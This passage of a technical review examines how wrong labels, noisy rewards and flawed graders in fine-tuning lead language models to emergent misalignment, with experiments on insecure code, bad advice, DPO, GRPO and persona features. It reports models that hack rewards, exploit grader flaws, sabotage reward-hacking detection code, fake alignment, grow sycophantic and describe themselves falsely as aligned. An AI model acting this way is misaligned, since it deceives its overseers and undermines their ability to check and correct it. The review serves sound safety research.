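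Misalignment also appeared sooner after fine-tuning on medical advice than after fine-tuning on code. No model trained on medical advice had a safe checkpoint later than step 4, and one had none, while the safe checkpoints for code came between steps 8 and 36. At the last safe checkpoint for medical advice, training loss had completed only 38.6% of its eventual fall on average, and no model had reached 90%. The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93% for code, which measures skill at the task instead of loss.

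Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between reckless medical advice and test sentences about harm and safety, so they also used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, to look for effects further from the training data. Seven of the 12 medical models became less truthful. Early stopping could have prevented the decline in four of these while keeping at least 90% of the improvement in loss. After training on insecure code, truthfulness fell in 13 runs, and early stopping could have prevented this in 11 of them with almost no effect on how well the model learned the task. In one of the other two, the last safe checkpoint came before the model had learned any of the task.

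Financial advice has less in common with questions about harm, but training on it can also misalign a model early. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples for two passes and tested them every 10 steps. In all 24 runs on risky financial advice or misleading professional advice, the misalignment rate exceeded 6% at one or more checkpoints. It did so at 217 of the 312 checkpoints in those runs, so a typical run probably first exceeded 6% about a third of the way through, during the first pass. The models may have learned most of the task by then. The exact timing is uncertain because each checkpoint was tested with only 72 answers.

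Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Misalignment reached 7.4–26.4% with the dangerous answers and stayed below 0.5% with the sensible ones, which shows that the wrong content was responsible for it.

### Why a single pass is not classical memorization

The word "overtraining" suggests the classical account of label noise, in which a network first learns a rule and later memorizes the exceptions. Both accounts imply that training should stop early, but they differ on what happens in the late phase.

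In the classical experiments, a network trains on the same wrong labels repeatedly. BERT began to memorize them after several passes through the data, and the small addition models after about 256 passes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, each model trained on every example only once. When DeepSeek-V3.1 began to change after step 8, it was training on new examples rather than repeating the first 1,000. A large model may remember some text after one exposure, but memorizing insecure code would not explain a threat of violence in a sentence about betrayal.

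The order of learning is also the reverse of the classical case, in which a model learns the correct labels first and stopping early leaves out most of the errors. A model trained only on insecure code learns to write insecure code first and changes on unrelated prompts later, so stopping early prevents only the later change. A developer who included the insecure code by accident would still get a model that writes insecure code.

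This agrees with the classifier theory's prediction for errors that share a pattern. The evidence is weaker for the further assumption that off-task behaviour changes at the same time as behaviour on the task. That assumption roughly fits the medical results, but in most of the insecure-code cases misalignment appeared clearly later than the change in task behaviour.

### Two stages or one gradual change

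Misalignment could appear late without a separate late stage of learning. Suppose that fine-tuning steadily strengthens a single tendency x to give harmful answers, and that each kind of prompt has a threshold b that x must overcome. Let the probability of a harmful answer be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − x))

with b = 2 for requests for code and b = 8 for unrelated questions. These numbers are only for illustration.

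| Tendency x | Insecure code | Loss on insecure code, −log p | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.13 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 98% | 0.02 | 12% |

When x reaches 4, the model has learned about 90% of the task and hardly ever gives a misaligned answer elsewhere. As x rises to 6, the rate of insecure code can rise only slightly, while misalignment increases more than sixfold. A lower threshold for prompts closer to the training data would make misalignment appear sooner, as it did with medical advice. A gradual change would also explain why Wang and colleagues found an internal feature active at 5% wrong data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

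On this account, it is misleading to call the model "overtrained", because its falling loss shows that it is still learning from the same data after the rate of insecure code levels off. Stopping early can still be good advice.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment increases gradually. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the fall in training loss, although in some cases the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

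They also looked for a way to learn the task equally well with less misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. A schedule that led to a safer solution would have produced a run with both a lower loss and a clearly better alignment score than another run. On the two largest sets of test questions, no run with a lower loss than another had an alignment score more than about 4 points higher out of 100. This result covers one model and one dataset, so it does not rule out a safer solution for insecure code.

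Training loss is nevertheless a poor warning sign of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that predicts misalignment from the loss alone, and on new datasets it missed 47% of the checkpoints above the 6% threshold. The two findings are compatible because the same loss can accompany very different misalignment rates on different datasets.

The original model also affects which questions get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the model's internal response to each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict the alignment score afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. Scores also tended to be lower on questions that the pretrained model had answered badly before any training as an assistant, although the average correlation was only about 0.3. Different datasets misaligned the same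 model on different questions, so the training data must account for much of the remaining variation.

The datasets include a rare test of real human mistakes. One set pairs chemistry questions from an online forum with their most upvoted answers, and another pairs the same questions with their most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Unless the popular answers were often wrong too, some of the effect came from something other than wrong answers.

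### Phases of behavioural change

A judge that scores only alignment can miss earlier changes in how a model writes. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change during fine-tuning into several kinds of behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report in their summary of that work that alignment made up about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Elsewhere they place the deterioration 97% of the way through training, which is a different claim from the 3% share. The order fits Schreiber and Goldstein's own results, but it fits equally well with a gradual change that reaches different thresholds at different times.

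Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in which the adapter's weights abruptly changed direction as the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues looked for this transition in Qwen2.5-14B while training it on risky financial advice. They saw a sudden turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, which began soon after the bad data started. When they later trained the same model on good advice and then on bad advice again, the turn did not recur.

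Rao and colleagues also found that risky advice produced larger gradients than safe advice, as the theory predicts for a model that already tends to give correct answers. However, the safe answers were considerably longer at first, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Remedies that keep the model close to the original

Stopping early and lowering the learning rate both limit how far the weights move. Theory supports this for scattered errors, because Li and colleagues proved that fitting wrong labels requires moving the weights further than learning the clean pattern does. The same reasoning may not hold when the bad examples share a harmful pattern. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which models became misaligned in general with a smaller change to the weights than they needed to become misaligned in only one subject. Strictly limiting how far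 the weights move could therefore favour general misalignment.

Developers can also restrict the model's outputs. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's:

L = cross-entropy + λ × KL divergence from the original model

They computed the divergence on the training examples and set λ to 0.1. The table shows its effect on Qwen2.5-7B, with one run per condition.

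| Training data | Misaligned on unrelated questions: no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned on the trained task: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed over 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions but only 31–62% of the bad behaviour on the trained task. A gradual change would produce this imbalance too, because a small reduction in x lowers the rate most on prompts with a high threshold.

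The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested it on algebra problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to 30–38%, but the model learned nothing when trained with the penalty. The penalty caused no such problem when the task was to answer questions in Faroese. Its protection may not last, since Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

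Penalising changes to the model's internal activations barely reduced misalignment, which was still 20–27% after training on the three kinds of advice. One possible reason is that the distance activations move is a poor measure of harm. In Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports experiment, training on sensible advice moved Llama's activations 72% as far along seven alignment-related directions as training on dangerous advice did, but it did not make the model misaligned.

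Adding selected examples worked better. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary examples, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by 94% on average, and the model still learned the bad behaviour on the trained task. As with other mixtures, some misalignment may remain on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

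Ustaomeroglu and Qu found 20 internal features that control misalignment, and penalised fine-tuning only when it pushed one of them in the harmful direction. The rest of the model was free to change. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% after one pass and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4%. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. By then, other features in the same layer could produce it, and penalising those features as well kept it lower.

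## Noisy preferences, noisy rewards and weaker labelers

In the experiments described so far, the wrong labels were answers that the model learned to imitate. Developers also train language models on judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether a program passes its tests. A judgement usually has only two possible values, so the classical theorems apply to it more directly than to free text.

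### Flipped preferences

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that names the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Let π be an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the original model. DPO computes

h = log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

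and minimizes L = −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant. The model's implied probability that the label is right is σ(βh).

A noisy label here is a pair in the wrong order. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, carried over the unbiased loss for classification. If a share ε of the pairs is flipped at random, their loss is

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(order as labelled) − ε × L(opposite order)] / (1 − 2ε)

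Suppose 20% of pairs are flipped (ε = 0.2) and the model gives the true order a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for a correct pair and 1.61 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07, and their average, 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07, is 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct pair. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that noise multiplies the number of pairs required by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the customs official example.

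They tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected loss scored 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean pairs.

Ordinary DPO did fairly well because random flips below 50% weaken a preference without reversing it. If the better answer always wins in clean labels and 40% of the labels are then flipped, a model that fits the noisy labels gives that answer a 60% chance of winning. Its βh is then about 0.4. Label smoothing, a common remedy, adds the losses for the given label and its reverse, with weights 1 − ε and ε. With ε = 0.4, this lowers the chance to 52% and βh to 0.08, which may explain why smoothing scored only 0.83.

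The correction needs the flip rate, and it assumes that flips are independent of the answers. But people who compare answers may share a bias, such as a preference for longer ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that noise that depends on the answers' features can seriously degrade a leading noise-robust method. In some of those settings, a method with no explicit correction often did better.

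### Graders that slow learning and graders that reverse it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program or a second model grades each one 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes solutions with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

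Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a grader that makes random errors. Let TPR be the share of correct solutions it accepts and FPR the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A correct solution then earns, on average, J = TPR − FPR more than a wrong one. If p is the model's probability of a wrong solution, s(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards and c is a positive constant, the simplest version of their equation is

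dp/dt = −c × [J/s(p)] × p²(1 − p)²

The sign of J alone determines whether wrong solutions die out (J > 0) or take over (J < 0). If the grader flips both kinds of verdict at rate η, J equals 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink the gap between good and bad rules.

The table compares two graders on a group of four correct and four wrong solutions. Its last row gives the accuracy Rad and colleagues measured after training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with each grader.

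| | Noise that slows learning | Noise that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 20% | 60% |
| J | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average reward in the group | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correct solutions, compared with the average | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Wrong solutions, compared with the average | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Accuracy on new problems after training | 18.6% | 0.16% |

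With a perfect grader, the model improved from about 12.8% to 20.8%. At J = 0 it barely changed, reaching 13.4%. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer solutions, which the software cut off and graded 0, and that this pushed J down further.

They conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not its outcome. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the equal outcome, because training ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy run still behind. The equation also gives a different endpoint when training penalizes departures from the original model, as it often does.

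Graders with the same J can lead to different accuracy, even when their errors are random. At J = 0.3, a strict grader that rejected 70% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones led to 16.0% accuracy, while a lenient grader that accepted every correct solution and 70% of wrong ones led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues attribute the gap to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formula predicts that errors disappear faster with the lenient grader at that stage. The early phase is a better explanation. When only 12.8% of solutions are correct, s(p) is about 0.19 for the strict grader and 0.44 for the lenient one, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the strict grader.

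Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Researchers have corrected graders' errors much as they corrected flipped preferences. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, and a correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, the same correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true noise rate.

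### Random rewards that helped

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, even though a reward assigned by coin toss has J = 0 and so should teach a model nothing. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by about 24. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

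Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.72, but the upper limit of 1.08 has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel, and behaviour that is already common becomes more common. In this model, that behaviour was reasoning by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, code appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, and answers with code tended to be correct more often.

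Other researchers dispute this account. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorized answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The gains also largely vanished on a mathematics competition from 2025. A third group argues that the clipping bias is too small to matter and reports gains in models other than Qwen.

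Some of the gain may come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math's initial score depends heavily on the format of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any training.

The prompts carry information that the rewards lack. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A model's behaviour can therefore change in a consistent direction even when its labels contain no information, and the direction depends on what the model already tends to do. An experimenter needs a control with random rewards before attributing a side effect to wrong ones.

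### Errors that a model can find and repeat

In supervised fine-tuning, the wrong labels are set before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples and can write more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so an error that is rare at first can spread to nearly all of its outputs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors only delayed learning. In other runs, the grader also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still mostly added correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving too soon. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared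 with 85.6% under a perfect grader.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared answers containing a given phrase with the average answer, as scored by a perfect grader. Common phrases that appeared in worse-than-average answers tended to cause collapse, while those in better-than-average answers caused a plateau. The grader's initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. A grader that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less harm than one that accepted errors on only one side, even though the one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start.

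Wrongful rejections were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

Real graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the grader, a language model, tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". Lenient grading does not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks with incomplete tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive, but in two families they did not disappear either. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs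 with real bugs.

### Wrong rewards and off-task behaviour

These experiments measured only the trained task. Wang and colleagues also tested how a wrong grader affects behaviour outside that task. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on requests for code and for health, legal and car-maintenance advice. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another, as a control, rewarded accurate ones. They repeated the experiment on a version of o3-mini without safety training.

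Models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training progressed. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues measured each model's misalignment at the last checkpoint where under 5% of its answers were incoherent. Many of the models were significantly misaligned at that point, and those without safety training were considerably worse. Safety training had made no such difference in supervised fine-tuning. Some of the misaligned models described themselves in their written reasoning as another character, such as a "bad boy".

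This result rules out one explanation for emergent misalignment, that the training answers carry hidden traces of a writer told to be wrong, because o3-mini generated its own answers and received only a score for each. The harmful disposition must have been easy to produce from what the model had already learned.

Reward hacking is a more realistic case than a grader that prefers wrong answers. The grader is meant to reward good work but has a flaw, and the model learns to exploit it. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to do this on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

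Anthropic found a stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The team told a pretrained model about possible hacks, through extra training documents or a prompt, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One hack was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. Once the model had learned to hack, it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it acted as an agent.

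An inoculation prompt that presented hacking as acceptable cut final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The graders' errors were the same in both conditions, so neither the noise rate nor J can explain the difference.

Realistic training thus adds evidence that off-task misalignment can appear without anyone writing harmful examples. A flawed test can be enough if the model finds the flaw. However, Anthropic's team gave the model knowledge of the hacks, which may matter a good deal. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, only two of eight models learned to hack without help. After training on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, two of six models began to hack within 100 steps.

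### Labels from a weaker model

Labels can also be noisy because the labeler knows less than the model it teaches. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had small language models label data and then fine-tuned larger ones on those labels. They measured the

performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeler) / (student trained on correct labels − weak labeler)

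If a labeler scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), indicates which errors a student corrects. It covers predictions of a number, measured by squared error, and assumes that the student picks the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of rules that includes the true one. Then

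student's error ≤ labeler's error − student's disagreement with the labeler

If the labeler's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from the labeler's labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student corrects the part of the labeler's errors that it cannot reproduce, so it removes scattered errors more easily than consistent ones. A student flexible enough to fit every weak label is not guaranteed to improve on the labeler.

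A model can even label its own data, for example by taking the most common of its answers as correct. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of these majority labels were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the resulting rewards were. If the true answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, an attempt that answers 9 still correctly gets no reward. The rewards stay mostly correct only while the wrong answers are scattered. In one longer run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

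*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether a better labeler gives better results. Consistency training fine-tunes a model on its own outputs, chosen or revised so that they agree with one another. Africa and Mani first trained Llama-3.1-8B to cheat on tasks with a flawed grading rule. They then applied consistency training, but replaced some of the model's labels with another model's. The table gives the average change in the rate of cheating across five methods.

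| Share of labels replaced | Labels from an 8B Llama model | Labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the weaker model helped, but labels from the stronger one nearly cancelled the benefit. If only the noise rate mattered, the stronger model's labels should have helped at least as much, since neither model had learned to cheat. Africa and Mani suggest that labels work better when they resemble what the student would write. They did not measure how accurate the labels were, so the test cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of style.

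The figures are also uncertain. The first row involves no replacement, so its two values should match, but they differ by more than five points. The paper also gives two starting rates, 22.78% and about 76%. A rate of 22.78% can't fall by 39 percentage points, so the changes may be relative.

In another experiment by Africa and Mani, correct labels alone produced a side effect. They trained models on about 20 examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Afterwards, the models often confirmed wrong proposals too, because nothing in the data distinguished checking the answer from agreeing with the user. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. The models agreed with users so reliably that the labels they generated were sycophantic too.

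## Models of how wrong answers spread to other tasks

Noisy-label theory cannot predict off-task behaviour because nothing in it links the prompts in a training set to prompts outside it. Researchers have proposed several links. Wrong answers may be evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and so about how that author would answer other prompts. Training on one prompt may change weights that the model uses for another. A general change in behaviour may also be easier to learn than a change limited to the trained task.

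### Wrong answers as evidence about their author

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several labelers working on the same items without knowing any of the correct labels. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each labeler disagrees with it. It then computes new answers, giving more weight to reliable labelers, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

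Suppose a worker who is wrong 10% of the time labels a photograph "cat", and two workers who are each wrong 40% of the time label it "dog". If these are the only possible labels and are equally common, the odds in favour of "cat" are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1

so the method overrules the majority.

A fine-tuning set usually has one answer per prompt and no record of who wrote it, so a developer cannot apply this method directly. But a pretrained model already gives most correct answers a high probability, and it learned from text by many kinds of writers, some careless, ignorant or malicious. If fine-tuning makes the model write more like one of these writers, its answer to any prompt could change.

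*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a version of this idea, in which language models group the people behind their training text into personas according to features they share. A model could then use a persona to tell true statements from false ones, and to extend a person's behaviour to contexts where the training text never showed it. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and an artificial setting.

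Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2023 that language models can also learn which sources to trust. They fine-tuned models on definitions marked with one of two arbitrary tags. Only the definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers in the training set. When the models later trained on new definitions, they relied more on those with the first tag, although nothing else in the new data showed which definitions were correct.

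### A threshold at 34% wrong answers

A simple calculation shows how a hidden author could produce a threshold. Suppose that one author wrote the whole training set, and that a good author gets 1% of answers wrong and a bad author 90%. The bad author is 90 times as likely as the good one to give a wrong answer (0.90/0.01). The good author is 9.9 times as likely as the bad one to give a right answer (0.99/0.10). If a share s of the answers is wrong, the evidence is balanced when

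s × log 90 = (1 − s) × log 9.9

which gives s = 0.34. Below 34% wrong answers the evidence favours the good author, and above it the bad one. With 6,000 examples the switch is abrupt. Even if bad authors are a million times rarer than good ones, the threshold only moves from 33.75% to 33.79%.

These error rates are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Other rates give very different thresholds, but the threshold always lies between the two rates.

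| Good author's error rate | Bad author's error rate | Share of wrong answers at which the evidence switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 34% |
| 23% | 99% | 75% |

The last row might suit insecure code, because ordinary programmers often leave security flaws by accident. That would fit the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, where misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because a model with two adjustable error rates can match almost any threshold.

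If each example may have its own author, there is no threshold. Fine-tuning then amounts to estimating the share of bad authors, b, from

s = 0.90b + 0.01(1 − b)

When 5% of the answers are wrong, b is 4.5%, and when 20% are wrong, it is 21%. Misalignment on other prompts should then rise steadily from the start. The flat misalignment scores at low noise rates favour a single author. But the persona feature in GPT-4o grew more active at 5% wrong answers, which suggests either many authors or a gradual change that the test questions do not detect at first.

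A visible cue can also indicate which author is writing, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags did. This would explain why GPT-4o, after training on poisonous fish recipes, gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips but not to plain questions. It would also explain why inoculation prompts work. If the prompt asks for bad answers, an obedient author would give them too, so the answers are no longer evidence of a bad author.

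### Persona features and steering

This account is right only if a language model internally represents types of author and fine-tuning acts on that representation. Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs learned about 2.1 million features from some of GPT-4o's pretraining text.

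The researchers measured how much each feature's average activity on the 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made misaligned versions behave better.

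The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responds to morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the fine-tuning domains the researchers examined. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

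Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned these personas in pretraining. A persona that gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning set more probable, so strengthening it reduces the loss. The persona also has other habits, which then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

The results suggest that there are several kinds of bad author. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for satire could produce factual errors. A model can evidently become less truthful without becoming more malicious, which matters for predicting the effects of random errors.

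Steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that the model has drawn a conclusion about who wrote its training data. "Persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the text that activates the feature. The researchers also selected the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, so finding that they cause it is unsurprising. Better evidence for the account is that the features come from pretraining text and that the same few recur across unrelated training subjects.

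### Models that act badly and call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning gave a model the character of a malicious author, the model should describe itself as malicious, or at least describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether this happens depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six sets of bad answers and asked each model 350 questions ten times. In another test, each model read descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and chose which it resembled more.

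| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the last three rows inverted personas. The pattern held when they showed a model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, although it picked its harmless ones 97% of the time. They found a similar split in Llama-3.1-70B.

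The hidden-author account could explain the inverted personas by assuming that a malicious author would lie about itself. That assumption would not explain why a model describes itself falsely after training on legal advice but accurately after training on medical advice. The lie would also have to be partial, because the inverted models rated themselves 0.28–0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

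In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, the direction that tracks harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the one that tracks self-assessment. Fine-tuning can apparently change one without much changing the other. The hidden-author account is consistent with this if a persona is a set of loosely connected traits that fine-tuning strengthens separately. But the account then predicts less, because a model that gives bad advice on one subject need not have the other traits of a bad character.

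### How training on one prompt changes another answer

The effect of one training example on another prompt can also be calculated without any reference to authors. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied this effect in language models, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it step by step. After one small step of gradient descent on a training example u, the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt o change by about

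Δ log p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

Here η is the learning rate. G(u) is the gap between the model's probabilities for u and the target, so it is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability. K(o, u) measures the similarity of the two prompts by multiplying together the gradients of their raw scores with respect to the weights. If the two prompts' scores depend on different weights, K is zero and training on u does not affect o. A(o) adjusts the result so that the probabilities for o still add up to one. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with η².

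Ren illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. Training a network on a 4 with the label "4" also makes it more likely to call a 9 a "4", even without any mislabeled 9s, because the two digits look alike. The training has almost no effect on how the network labels a 0. As training continues, the similarities change a good deal in size but their ranking stays fairly stable, so these small effects can build up. They fade near the end of training, as the network fits the 9s correctly.

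The same calculation works for fine-tuning if it treats each token of the answer as a separate label. Ren tested it on Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training prompts. Training on an answer at first made rephrased versions of it more likely, then made them less likely once the model had nearly fitted the target. The same words in scrambled order became less likely from the start. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such effects may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts from the training answer to another.

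### Consistent pushes and random pushes

The formula also predicts that wrong answers have a much larger effect when they share a pattern. Suppose each of 6,000 wrong answers changes the model's tendency to give harmful answers on other subjects by one unit. If every change is toward harm, they add up to 6,000 units. If each is equally likely to be toward harm or away from it, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √6,000, or 77 units, which is not much more than 60 consistent errors could produce.

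A slight tendency shared by many wrong answers can outweigh their random differences. If 6,000 wrong answers each push the model by one unit, and 5% of each push is consistent while the rest is random, the consistent part adds up to 300 units, about four times the random part. Errors that look unrelated to a reader could thus have a large combined effect if their pushes on the model share a small consistent part.

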